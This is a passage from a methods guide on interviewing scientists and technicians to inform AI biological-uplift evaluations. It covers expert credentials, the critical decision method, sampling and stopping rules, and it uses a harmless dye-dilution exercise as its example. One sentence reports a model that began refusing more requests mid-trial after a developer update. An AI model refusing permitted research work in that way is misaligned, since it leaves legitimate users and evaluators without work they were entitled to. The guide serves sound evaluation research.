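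Other knowledge comes from working in a particular laboratory, and a visiting professor would have to ask a technician for it. A scientist interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of AI assistance with physical scientific work, said that planning an entire experiment meant arranging tasks across several work stations, which required first-hand knowledge of the laboratory's layout.

The threat model also affects which learners are most useful to interview. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. If the threat model centers on such a person, the best informant may be a chemist who moved into biology two years ago and can still tell which old skills carried over and which they had to relearn. An undergraduate would know little about this, and a lifelong biologist would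 know even less.

### Whether credentials predict accuracy

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested the common assumption that better-regarded experts give better answers. The study ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010, with 123 experts in fields such as public health, biosecurity and ecology. Each workshop had 13 to 25 participants, from relative novices to people with decades of experience and more than 200 publications.

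The participants briefly described their backgrounds, taking about a minute each in some workshops. Each participant then privately rated everyone present, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they expected that person to answer questions about the subject. The average rating a person received from the others was the measure of their status. Next, the participants estimated five to ten quantities whose true values the organisers could check, for example against experimental results not yet published. Most of them then discussed the group's estimates and answered again in private.

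Burgman and colleagues scored the answers by first putting every question on a common scale, which ran from the lowest to the highest value among the group's answers and the true value. They then averaged each person's distance from the truth on a logarithmic scale, so that a single wild guess would not dominate the score. A perfect score was 0, and the largest possible error on a question was 0.31.

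The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Status rose with years of experience in every workshop, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It correlated even more strongly with people's ratings of themselves, at 0.68 to 0.94. But status was a poor guide to the size of their errors. Its correlations with error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards, where a negative figure means that higher-status people were more accurate. None of these twelve correlations was statistically significant.

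Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them. Their figures don't rule out a weak relationship, because the workshops were too small to detect one. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and the correlation in one workshop of that size fell just short. Nine of the twelve correlations were negative, and their average, weighted by the number of people, is about −0.18 both before and after discussion, which would account for roughly 3% of the variation in accuracy. Since nobody answered more than ten questions, luck must have affected individual scores and may have hidden part of any real relationship. An effect this small would still be little help in choosing between two candidates.

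An evaluator who can ask several experts also doesn't need to find the most eminent one. In five of the six workshops, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as its best-regarded member, or more accurate. In the sixth, that member did slightly better.

Other studies have reached similar results. In a study of 76 people who estimated quantities concerning the Great Barrier Reef, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports no clear difference in performance by title, age, employer or previous experience of giving expert advice on the reef. Publication showed some promise as a credential. The 54 participants who had published at least one technical report or reviewed paper were better calibrated than the other 22, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using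 structured groups*, people judged whether published research findings would hold up when others repeated the studies. Their education, publications and experience showed no detectable relationship with accuracy, but their scores on a numeracy test showed a moderate one.

People with the same credential can also differ widely. OpenAI had experts with doctorates answer its multiple-choice questions on laboratory know-how. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an expert who did better than about four-fifths of the group scored only 63%, while the experts' consensus answers scored 80%.

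Participants in most of these studies gave numbers or probabilities, so the results apply mainly to choosing estimators. They don't show whether a professor or a technician better explains why a measurement fails. The argument for sampling by task is simply that people can't describe from experience what they have never done.

### When experience produces reliable judgement

Some psychologists have found that professionals make biased and inconsistent judgements, while others have found experts far superior to novices in almost every respect. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both groups were right about the experts they had studied. The first had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the second people in more stable fields, such as physics. He argued that competence depends on knowledge of the field, certain psychological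 traits, cognitive skills, good decision strategies, and a task that allows expertise to develop, and that researchers had neglected the role of the task.

His review found real expertise in astronomers, test pilots, accountants, and judges of livestock, soil and grain. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their jobs and not others.

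Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, turned a similar idea into a test for when to trust professional intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds. They agreed that the environment has to contain reliable cues, and that the person has to have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

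A technician who measures dye samples meets both conditions. When the dilutions are right, the readings plotted against concentration fall close to a straight line, so the technician can spot a mistake within minutes. The head of the laboratory, who sees only the final report, gets less feedback, and later. Someone who estimates how many small groups could complete a biological weapon gets almost no feedback, because attempts are rare and usually secret. Seniority does not make up for the lack of feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite research in which experienced experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

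Feedback can also mislead. In one story, an early twentieth-century physician seemed able to predict which patients would soon develop a particular infection. He confirmed his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself. A laboratory supervisor could make a milder version of this mistake by giving the worst pipettes to the students they expect to fail. The results would then appear to confirm the supervisor's judgement.

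Kahneman and Klein call an uneven pattern of skill within one job "fractionated expertise", and they think it is the norm. This is a problem because neither the professional nor an observer can easily tell where the skill stops. The professional's confidence doesn't show it either, since correct and incorrect intuitions can feel the same to them. Kahneman and Klein advise examining the environment and the person's history of learning it, which interviewers can do roughly with the grid's questions about frequency and failure.

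The choice of question can matter more than the choice of expert. Among the weather forecasters studied in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), differences between tasks were much greater than differences between forecasters. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* argues that experts' advantage over novices should be largest for problems with some structure but no fixed recipe. In its experiment, experts given such a problem used fewer pieces of information than novices, chose more revealing ones, and were more accurate. For a step in the dye exercise that comes with clear instructions, a recent learner may therefore be as good a source as a veteran, whose time is better spent explaining how to trace a fault.

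### Who is missing from the sample

Most practitioners learned in institutions with working instruments, reliable supplies and an experienced colleague nearby. They can overestimate or underestimate how hard the work would be for someone without these things. They may think an instrument is essential when a patient amateur could manage with a cheaper one, or forget how often they needed the colleague's help. An interviewer can ask what they took for granted in their laboratory. Recruiting a few people from schools or community laboratories with little equipment also helps.

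People who gave up are even harder to find. Suppose that 100 people try to teach themselves the dye exercise, and 20 succeed after about three weeks while 80 give up. An evaluator who interviews only the 20 will hear that it takes three weeks, and may never learn about the other 80. Laboratories seldom publish their failures either. Evaluators can learn about some of these failures from teachers and course records, which cover students who dropped out as well as those who finished.

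Recruiters often find experts by asking other experts, which tends to bring in people who already agree. *Uncertainty in experts' judgments exposes the vulnerability of research reporting anecdotes*, a study of claims about animal intelligence, warns that a small group of closely associated researchers may form the same opinion without realising it. In the Great Barrier Reef study, most participants came through professional networks or other participants' recommendations, and how they were recruited made no clear difference to how well they performed individually. However, people can be equally accurate on average and still share a mistake. If ten interviewees trained with the same supervisor, their agreement about why the dye readings drift may come from that shared training and add little independent evidence.

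Specialists can also misjudge work in their own field. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers forecast whether other laboratories would get the same results from published experiments. For studies in their own specialty, 63% of their forecasts put the chance of success at 75% or higher, compared with 51% for other studies. Their forecasts were no more accurate in their own specialty, and possibly a little less. If this optimism extends to laboratory work in general, specialists will underestimate how often other people fail at it.

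Donoughe, in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, describes the opposite error. He spent 16 years as a research biologist before directing the AI group at SecureBio. He says the group has found that scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to write down what they know, how capable they are, and how much they agree with one another. He gives no figures, and SecureBio has some stake in the conclusion because it makes written tests of biological skill. But his claim is plausible, and an interviewer can check it on a small scale by asking the expert to explain a supposedly indescribable step to a beginner.

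Because practitioners overestimate some difficulties and underestimate others, an evaluator can't correct their ratings by raising or lowering all of them. When a practitioner calls a step hard, it is better to ask how many attempts the last beginner needed and what that beginner was doing wrong.

### How far established experts disagree

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked biosecurity experts whether recent advances in AI had changed their priorities. It withheld their names so that they could speak candidly. *Anonymous answers* contains twelve replies from a group that included government policymakers, grantmakers and researchers, all mid-career or more senior.

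One expert said ChatGPT posed no threat and dismissed the idea that language models could widen access to dangerous biotechnology as "hyperbolic sci-fi stories". Another expected knowledge barriers to fall faster than they had once thought, and worried most that a model would tell would-be attackers what they needed to ask, because most would not know. A third had heard for 20 years that some new technology would make everyone capable of bioterrorism, and found the current discussion a little too alarmist. A fourth thought technical work once expected to take decades might become feasible in months or years.

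An evaluator who interviewed only Experts 3, 5 and 9 from this group would be fairly reassured about chatbots, while one who interviewed only Experts 4, 7 and 10 would be alarmed, even though any rule based on seniority would have accepted both panels.

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the experts had different tools in mind. The expert who dismissed chatbots worried about specialised AI systems for biological design, and wanted the US government to pay for better screening of DNA orders. Several others also favoured controls at the point where a digital design becomes physical material, so the group agreed more about remedies than about the threat.

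The replies also have limits as evidence. They mention the AI summit that Rishi Sunak hosted as British prime minister in 2023, when models were much weaker than today's. The experts were asked about priorities, so their answers reveal little about which parts of laboratory work are hard. One expert had not worked on AI personally and thought that nobody was yet an established expert on its effects in biology. Another said that only a small number of people worldwide had spent more than a few hundred hours on the problem. A long career in biosecurity therefore did not guarantee experience with AI's effects in biology.

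Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published in 2026, reports that informed people continue to disagree about how worried to be as newer models appear. People with long bench experience disagree too. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory work, who gave her a more reassuring picture than the headlines suggest. Jia and colleagues also have long bench experience but are much less reassured. Olvera's explanation is that AI researchers start from the ways a model could help, while practitioners start from whatever most limits the work. An interviewer can ask every participant about both.

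A sample should therefore include people who doubt the evaluator's working assumption. A team that suspects models give beginners a great deal of help needs someone who thinks physical skill will stop them, while a team confident that hands-on skill is a strong barrier needs someone who has seen amateurs acquire it quickly. Kahneman and Klein's collaboration is encouraging because they expected to disagree on many issues but found, over several years, that they agreed on most of them. Their sharpest remaining differences were emotional.

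Sceptics have to be open to evidence too. In 1993 the psychologist Frances Rauscher and her colleagues reported that listening to Mozart briefly improved people's scores on reasoning tests. When many other researchers failed to find a significant benefit, she replied that they weren't good enough at running experiments, as The New York Times (2026) recounts. Researchers eventually found little evidence that the effect exists. An expert could similarly dismiss almost any result in a trial with novices by saying that those who failed were unusually clumsy or those who succeeded were unusually gifted. To prevent this, the evaluator can ask the expert beforehand what a fair attempt would involve and which result would change their mind.

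A team can use Klein's "premortem" method to spot a lopsided sample before the interviews begin. Its members imagine that their project has already failed and take two minutes to write down every reason they can think of. In this case, they would imagine that the interviews had given a badly wrong picture of the work. Someone might write that every technician came from the same university, or that nobody had spoken to a student who failed.

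### Checking claims of expertise and interests

Candidates' ratings of themselves are convenient but not very informative. In the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues, they closely matched peers' ratings, which were themselves a poor guide to accuracy. A willingness to admit ignorance may be more informative. In the study of whether research findings would hold up, more accurate participants were more likely to say that a claim lay outside their field. This result is only tentative because it came from an exploratory analysis, but it is a reason to ask a few more questions of a candidate who claims to know every row of the grid.

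The simplest check of hands-on experience is to ask about a particular occasion, such as when the candidate last measured a set of dye samples, which instrument they used, what went wrong and how they responded. Vague answers are a warning. Someone who can discuss the work fluently but can't do it, which Collins and Evans call having only interactional expertise, could also answer well, so a recruiter can also ask for a redacted notebook page, a training record or a colleague's confirmation.

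Interviewers can also ask candidates questions that draw on hands-on experience. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* describes troubleshooting questions that only people who have tried the procedure are supposed to be able to answer. A harmless equivalent would be to ask why a sample of pale dye suddenly seems to absorb nearly all the light. The sample container may be in sideways, since many have two clear sides and two frosted ones, and most people who have used them have made this mistake. A candidate at home could get this answer from an AI model, so a short demonstration at the bench is better where practical.

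Anyone who will supply estimates should also answer some questions with known answers. Burgman and colleagues recommend that these resemble the judgements the expert will later make, and suggest drawing them from unpublished results or data from other places. Experts may be less reluctant than organisers fear, since only one of the 124 people who attended the workshops refused to make their estimates available.

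Conflicts of interest need separate checks. A paid adviser may hope for more work from the company whose model they are judging. If the model's filters block a biologist's legitimate research, that biologist has a reason to rate the danger low, while someone who raises money to prevent biological attacks has a reason to rate it high. Specialists who have argued publicly that the work is easy, or hard, have a reason to stick to that view.

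Asking candidates to declare their interests is more practical than excluding everyone who has one, which would leave few people to interview. The evaluator can collect the declarations before the interview, record them with the answers, and pay a fee that does not depend on the findings. The evaluator can then check whether a conclusion still holds without the people who share a particular interest. One board at the US National Academies discusses conflicts of interest and balance every year, covering all its members. Balance is a separate concern because a panel can lean heavily one way even when no member has money at stake.

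### When a credential is useful evidence

A credential is most useful when it is recent and certifies the task itself. A dated record showing that someone trained on a certain instrument and passed a practical test is enough to answer several of the grid's questions. A degree is less specific, but it helps separate people who know a field from those who don't. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally estimate facts within their own field better than lay people do. Their results concern the harder problem of ranking experts against one another.

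To test whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, as Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons requires, an evaluator needs people who can recognise work of that standard. Publications and a strong reputation are sensible ways to find them, although the evaluator still has to check what each candidate has done personally. Institutional credentials, such as a security clearance or an accountable employer, may be a reason to trust someone with sensitive information during interviews, but they are not evidence that the person's judgements are accurate.

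A certificate from last spring's instrument training is better evidence than a chemistry professorship that someone can answer a question about measuring dye samples. But the professor is probably the better person to ask whether the dye would change colour in acidic water.

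## Conducting interviews that bring out unspoken knowledge

If an interviewer asks the technician how to do the dye exercise, the technician will probably say something like "make the dilutions, set the instrument to zero with plain water, read the samples and plot the line". This is correct, but a beginner with only these instructions would soon get stuck, because experts leave out much that they no longer notice. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for recovering what experts leave out, especially the decisions they make and the cues they respond to.

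### How much experts leave out

The most detailed measurements come from surgery. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined three experts at the University of Southern California who taught an emergency operation to open a patient's airway. The researchers filmed and transcribed the lessons, then interviewed the experts, who first described the operation freely and then answered prompts. With the help of three more surgeons, the researchers drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps, made up of 27 actions, 14 points of clinical knowledge and 5 decisions.

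While teaching, the experts left out an average of 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action, rather than just naming it, only 13% of the time. In the interviews, they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after prompting.

The lesson figures may exaggerate the problem, because a transcript does not record what a surgeon showed with their hands. But the experts covered about 40% of the steps in the lessons, only slightly less than in free description, so demonstration probably explains little of the gap. The study could also undercount omissions, because the list of steps came from surgeons too, partly through the same kind of interview, and would lack any step that surgeons never think to mention. The design also can't show whether the experts had forgotten a step or assumed that everyone knew it, but an evaluator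 needs to ask about it in either case.

Three surgeons and five decisions are weak evidence for a general rule. *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* (Yates, Feldon and Clark) gives a similar figure for complex tasks in general, with experts omitting about 70% of their decisions when they describe one. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) also reports that research in various fields points to frequent omissions. Yates and Clark worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent confirmations. The percentage will vary with the task, so the safer conclusion is that unprompted accounts leave out a great deal, especially decisions.

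Researchers have also measured whether better interviews lead to better teaching. Clark (2014), in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, reports that learning rises by an average of 45% when instruction draws on cognitive task analysis instead of current methods. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that earlier studies of this benefit changed both the source of the content and the design of the lessons, so some of the gain may have come from better lesson design.

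A single prompted interview still left out a third of the surgical steps. If three experts each covered 66% and their omissions were independent, together they would miss only 0.34³, or about 4%. Experts who trained in the same way probably forget many of the same steps, so the true figure would be higher. This is another reason to recruit people from different workplaces.

### The critical decision method

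Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method while studying fire commanders. It builds on Flanagan's critical incident technique (1954), in which people describe particular events. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) adds questions about how an expert tells similar situations apart, judges whether a case is typical and picks out important cues.

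The interviewer begins by helping the expert choose a real incident. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, looked for errors and for events from the previous three months in which someone with less experience might have failed. The incident can be as undramatic as a failed set of dye readings. *Ambulance professionals' adaptations in prehospital services* explains that a "critical" incident is one that prompts an action with a significant effect on the result, whether or not anyone was in danger.

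Fire commanders could still remember incidents well a year or more later, but lives had sometimes been at stake. A technician may forget a bad set of readings within weeks, so it helps to have their notebook at hand during the interview. In *Phenotypes of Management Reasoning Struggle in Postgraduate Medical Education*, a study of struggling trainee doctors, the interviewer encouraged supervisors to review their records before and during the interview.

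The expert then tells the whole story, with as few interruptions as possible. Klein and MacGregor found that this made the interviewer a listener instead of an interrogator and made people more cooperative. Telling the story this way also lets the expert decide what was important before the interviewer's questions suggest an answer.

Next, the interviewer and the expert build a timeline together. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), recommends including both physical events and what the person noticed and thought at the time. In Hoffman's *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005), the interviewer goes over the finished timeline with the expert, who corrects and adds to it. Going through the events again often brings back details, and Klein and MacGregor note that researchers had found a similar approach useful with eyewitnesses.

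The interviewer can now stop at each important point and ask about cues, goals, earlier cases that came to mind, mistakes and missing information. Interviews of this kind showed that fire commanders use the colour of smoke to judge the heat of a fire. One commander moved a crowd back because he remembered a billboard that had crashed into the street after its supports burned away. A commander asked only "How do you fight a fire?" would probably mention neither detail.

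Questions about choices need more care. In Klein and MacGregor's model, experienced commanders recognise a situation as typical and consider the usual response first. They may adjust or reject it, but they don't compare options side by side. Someone who is asked "Which options did you weigh?" may politely invent a comparison. It is safer to ask what they did next, whether anything else crossed their mind, and then what another person might have done.

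In the last questions, the interviewer changes the facts of the case. Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases*, used the method with ten specialists who averaged 18.5 years of experience. After each had gone through a difficult case in detail, the interviewer asked, for example, how they would have responded to a different infection. The study found that specialists often chose to watch and wait instead of prescribing antibiotics. A list of steps would easily omit this, because waiting involves no action to record.

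For a biological uplift evaluation, the most useful change is to ask the expert what a beginner would have done in their place. The interviewer should describe the person in the threat model, because "a beginner" is too vague. Hoffman's scale of proficiency has seven levels, from someone totally ignorant of a field to a master, and separates novices with minimal exposure from apprentices well into their training. The expert's answer will still be a guess. *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition* avoids relying on such guesses by using the method to compare specialists in congenital heart disease with emergency doctors who treat the same patients. An evaluator could similarly ask a technician and a recent learner about the same kind of failure.

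The method works best on events that stood out, so it can miss routine steps that experienced people rarely get wrong. Some results also depend on interpretation. Klein and MacGregor describe their analysis of decision points as "largely inferential". They also warn that people who dislike talking may avoid such interviews, even if they are the best qualified.

A second pass through the whole procedure can cover the routine steps. In the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, surgeons answer questions about each step in turn, including what is missing from the description, what good and bad performance look like, and which errors they have made or seen. The interviewers for *How well do software assistants for minimally invasive partial nephrectomy*, a study of kidney surgery, randomized the order of their prompts about each step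 so that the same prompt didn't always come last, when people were tired.

### Thinking aloud, observation and following instructions

Interviews depend on memory, but an evaluator can also collect information while someone works. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists interviews, observation and "think-aloud" protocols, in which people say what they are thinking as they work. Researchers often combine these methods. For example, *Work Content of General Practitioners in Beijing, China* added incident interviews to its observations to learn about challenging cases and work outside the clinic.

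| Method | Useful for finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interview about a real incident | Cues, reasons, rare failures | Routine steps; details the person has forgotten |
| Thinking aloud during the work | What someone notices, in the order they notice it | Movements too quick or automatic to describe |
| Watching or filming the work | Actions that the expert doesn't know they perform | Reasons; decisions not to act; failures that don't happen that day |
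| Having a beginner follow the expert's instructions | Missing steps and unclear wording | Problems that this beginner happens to avoid |

Thinking aloud can interfere with the work, because a technician who has to describe how their thumb is moving may start pipetting badly. The interviewer can ask them to talk only between movements, or film them and ask them to explain the footage afterwards.

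The last method checks most directly for omissions. The technician writes instructions for the dye exercise, and a beginner follows them exactly while the technician watches without speaking. An observer records every pause, question and mistake. The technician then adds whatever was missing, and a different beginner tries the new version, because the first has already learned from the attempt.

The second attempt also helps show which kind of tacit knowledge was missing. If adding one sentence solves the problem, the missing knowledge was the weak kind. If the beginner understands the sentence but still draws up the wrong volume, the obstacle is probably physical skill. The method suits only harmless tasks, and evaluators have to find a safe substitute for anything else.

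### A model interview guide

Preparation saves the expert's time. Hoffman describes a study of people who interpret aerial photographs, in which the researchers read the basic literature first because asking an expert "What is limestone?" would have made no sense. But experts also use rules that official procedures would be unlikely to include. A weather forecaster told Hoffman's team that she counted how many floors of the city-centre buildings she could see below the fog. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would be grounded until after lunch.

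The guide below combines the stages of the critical decision method with questions about the threat model. It takes about 70 minutes and covers the dye exercise. An interviewer should try it on one or two people first and expect to rewrite some of the questions. For a real threat model, the project's security rules will limit what the interviewer may ask.

| Minutes | Question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
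| 5 | Which parts of the exercise have you done yourself, and when was the last time? | To confirm the recruiter's record and avoid topics the person knows only by hearsay |
| 5 | Can you think of a recent occasion when it went wrong, or nearly did, and your experience made a difference? | To get a real event instead of a textbook summary |
| 10 | What happened, from start to finish? | To hear what the expert considers important before any other question influences them |
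| 10 | This is the order of events as I understood it. What have I missed or put in the wrong place? | To bring back forgotten details and correct the interviewer |
| 10 | At this point, what did you see, hear or feel that mattered? | To find the cues |
| 5 | What did you do next, and did anything else cross your mind? | To learn about choices without assuming that the expert compared options |
| 10 | What would a chemistry graduate who had never used this instrument have done here? | To find out what experience contributed, for a specified person |
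| 5 | What would you have suspected if every reading had been wrong? | To find out where the expert's rule stops applying |
| 5 | What equipment or help would you have struggled without? | To bring out what the expert takes for granted in their workplace |
| 5 | Who might disagree with you, and what would they say? | To find other explanations and people to interview |

### From an answer to a coded finding

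The following interview is invented. A technician begins with the short summary of the dye exercise given above. The interviewer asks for a recent failure, and the technician remembers two students the previous month whose plot "went wrong halfway".

Each student makes the second dilution from the first, the third from the second, and so on. The timeline shows that the pair's first two readings were on the expected line and the next three were too low. The interviewer asks what the technician noticed. "They were all low by about the same amount, a fifth or so. If it's bad pipetting, they're all over the place." The technician had asked the students how they mixed the second tube, and they said they gave it one swirl. They had then taken liquid for the third tube from near the top, where there was less dye, and the error had carried through to every later tube. The technician told them to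 turn the capped second tube over ten times and remake the rest, and the new readings were on the line.

The technician thinks a beginner would have measured the same samples again, got the same low readings and concluded that they were right. If all five readings had been low, the technician would have suspected the original dye solution.

The interviewer now has four findings that were missing from the first answer. A coder, who labels passages of the transcript by what they reveal, records them as follows.

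| What the technician said | Code | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the capped tube over ten times | Omitted step | One swirl may not mix a tube well enough for the next dilution | Worked on this occasion; ten may be more than necessary |
| All low by about the same amount | Cue | A constant proportional error after one point suggests a mistake carried forward | One technician's rule; ask others |
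| A beginner would measure the same samples again | Expected beginner error | Repeating the measurement can give false reassurance | A guess; check by watching beginners |
| If all five were low, suspect the dye solution | Limit of the rule | Where the error begins helps to show its cause | Hypothetical; the technician described no such case |

The first finding is weak tacit knowledge, since the technician could state it easily once someone asked about a real failure. The second may be harder to use than to state, because a student has to recognise the pattern on a real plot. Keeping the technician's words beside the coder's interpretation lets someone else challenge the interpretation. The status column matters because a clear explanation can easily start to look like an established fact after two people have copied it into other documents.

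### Interviews with people who run uplift trials

Researchers who run uplift trials have practical knowledge that their published reports often leave out. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of these researchers about what makes such trials difficult. RCTs are randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the model. The interviews covered 16 trials, six of them on biology or biological risk.

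The team first searched the literature and found 106 articles, ten of them relevant. It contacted the researchers who wrote those ten, people from four AI developers, and researchers from other trials that two of its senior members knew about. It also asked every interviewee to suggest one or two more people. Of the 53 people it approached, 16 took part, unpaid, in July and August 2025.

The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer had a script but could follow up on interesting answers. They were scheduled for 60 minutes and lasted between 30 and 70. The script allowed five minutes for the person's background, one minute for the number of trials they had run, 15 for the design of a particular trial, 25 for its difficulties and five for closing questions. For each difficulty, the interviewer asked how it could have affected the results, whether it was specific to AI, and how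 people had tried to deal with it. One closing question asked what the expert would fix in the field if they could wave a wand.

Although the script doesn't use the critical decision method, since it has no timeline or questions about cues, it asks about a particular trial before turning to difficulties, which gives people something specific to remember. One expert recalled that, while the team was designing a cybersecurity trial, the model began refusing more requests. Its developer had updated it, and the researchers could no longer use the earlier version. In a three-month trial, an update like this could mean that different participants were using effectively different models.

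Software transcribed the recordings and the team checked the transcripts. Four authors independently proposed codes after reading two randomly chosen interviews, and the team combined these into a common list. Two people then independently coded each transcript, and nobody coded an interview they had conducted. The team chose not to calculate how often the coders agreed, because it wanted to interpret the experts' main concerns and was not making objective or predictive claims. The main text reports 30 codes in seven categories, but the list in the appendix has 39 entries under eight headings. Fourteen of those entries describe the kind of statement, such as "problem" or "effective solution", instead of its topic.

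Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges and nine possible solutions from the interviews. Most solutions apply to several challenges, so the table gives one example for each.

| Challenge | A proposed response |
|---|---|
| The tasks cover only some of the routes to the outcome of interest | Shared libraries of tasks |
| It is unclear what the comparison group should be allowed to use | Common conventions for baselines and control groups |
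| The people of greatest interest are hard or impossible to recruit | Studying staged product releases, which give some users access before others |
| Participants differ in how well they use AI | Measuring this skill, training people or taking it into account in the analysis |
| The model changes during the trial | Access to a fixed version |
| People share what they learn, or the comparison group uses AI secretly | Restricted computers, separate groups and an amnesty for those who admit to it |
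| Participants know they have AI, and their expectations affect the result | Further analysis after the trial |
| Commercial secrecy or security prevents full reporting | Advisory boards, and fuller reports for approved readers |
| Results may not apply to other models or later dates | A clearly stated baseline |

The ninth solution was to use AI to speed up the research, for example by having AI agents try out a trial's tasks before people do. Paskov and colleagues caution that agents may behave differently from people and should not replace them.

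They acknowledge that their sample was small and that those who agreed to talk may have differed from those who did not. Thirteen of the 16 interviewees were men, 14 worked for institutions based in the United States, and only one came from an AI company, despite repeated attempts to recruit more. They also treat their classification of the challenges, including how specific each is to language models, as a matter of judgement.

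The interviews also can't show how important the challenges specific to AI are compared with the ordinary difficulties of running a trial, because experts were told to concentrate on the AI-specific ones. The paper doesn't report how many experts raised each challenge, so readers can't tell which are the most common. It is still a good source of problems for a trial's designers to check.

### Deciding when to stop

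Researchers often stop interviewing at saturation, when new interviews no longer add findings, but they disagree about how many people this takes. *Insights on Public Health Professionals Non-technical Skills in an Emergency Response*, which used the critical decision method with ten people, gives five or six experts as the usual number, while the surgical framework puts it at more than 15. Paskov and colleagues noticed few new themes in their later interviews, and interviewees kept recommending people the team had already listed, but the team did not formally analyze saturation.

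No fixed number of interviews suits every project, because saturation, the point at which interviews stop producing new findings, depends on how varied the interviewees are and how detailed the findings need to be. Suppose five technicians, interviewed in turn, contribute 11, 6, 3, 1 and 0 new findings about the dye exercise. The evaluator might reasonably stop interviewing technicians, but a teacher could still add five new findings.

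*Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* shows how large the differences between roles can be. It divided a spinal operation into 21 steps for surgeons, 20 for nurses and 22 for anaesthetists. Surgeons and nurses had 18 in common, but anaesthetists shared only five with either group. Interviewing surgeons until they had nothing new to say would have revealed little about the anaesthetists' work.

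Rare failures are also easy to miss. If one practitioner in five has seen a particular failure, and everyone who has seen it mentions it, the chance that six interviews miss it is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. With 16 interviews, the chance falls to about 3%. If only two-thirds of those who have seen the failure mention it, these chances rise to about 42% and 10%. They would be higher still if the interviewees came from the same few laboratories.

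Evaluators should set a stopping rule before the interviews begin. For example, they might interview at least four people in each relevant group, then stop when three interviews in a row add nothing that would change a test. They should track each threat model separately, since many interviews about trained technicians may leave questions about beginners unanswered. If money or time runs out before they meet this rule, they should report that and not claim saturation.

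### Leading questions, group discussion and disagreement

The question "How much hands-on skill does mixing require?" is leading because it assumes that mixing requires some. A technician who wants to be helpful will probably find something to say. "What happened after they added the dye?" leaves open whether mixing was difficult. Follow-up questions can also mislead if the interviewer asks for more detail only when an answer supports what they already believe. Someone who did not conduct the interviews can check a few transcripts for this.

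An interviewer also influences people by revealing what others have said. If the interviewer mentions that "most people find pipetting the hardest part", the next person may agree to avoid seeming unusual. It is better to hear someone's own account first and bring up other views at the end. The interviewer can then say that another technician had a different explanation, without naming the technician or saying how many people agreed.

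Group interviews can hide disagreement. Klein and MacGregor observe that experts may be unwilling to disagree with one another for professional reasons, which makes their public statements less useful. In a meeting about the dye exercise, the head of the laboratory might say that students fail because they can't do the calculation, and a technician who sees badly mixed tubes every week might say nothing. The record would then show agreement. Interviewing people separately before any discussion records what each of them thinks. A group discussion can still be useful afterwards, especially for communal knowledge.

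The project's purpose should determine how to handle any differences that remain between experts. In *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression*, a study of a hand operation, five surgeons revised a description until they had a "single, optimum method", which makes sense if the aim is one standard procedure. *Development of Surgical Error Reduction System (SERS) for Laparoscopic Appendectomy* describes a plan to record acceptable variations in technique along with the best ones. Recording variations suits an evaluation better, because someone with a different background might succeed by a method that most experts would not choose.

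Averaging ratings can hide why experts disagree. Suppose one technician rates the difficulty of mixing at 2 out of 10 and another rates it at 9. The average, 5.5, describes neither person's experience. In a follow-up call, the evaluator might learn that the first laboratory has a machine that shakes the tubes, while students in the second mix them by hand. The evaluator should then record two findings, each with its conditions, and check which equipment the threat model allows.

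Sometimes experts disagree even when they have the same equipment and the same kind of beginner in mind. The evaluator can then write down both claims, what each expert has seen that supports their claim, and what observation would settle the question. If the disagreement is about mixing, the evaluator could watch ten beginners prepare the dilutions by hand and count how many sets of readings come out wrong.

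## Asking experts for probabilities and combining their answers

Experts have to estimate failure rates for many of the steps in a real threat model because nobody has measured them, or could do so safely. Test designers mainly want to know how often people with a given level of skill fail at a step, how much that rate would change with help, and how high a model would have to score on a test to warrant concern.

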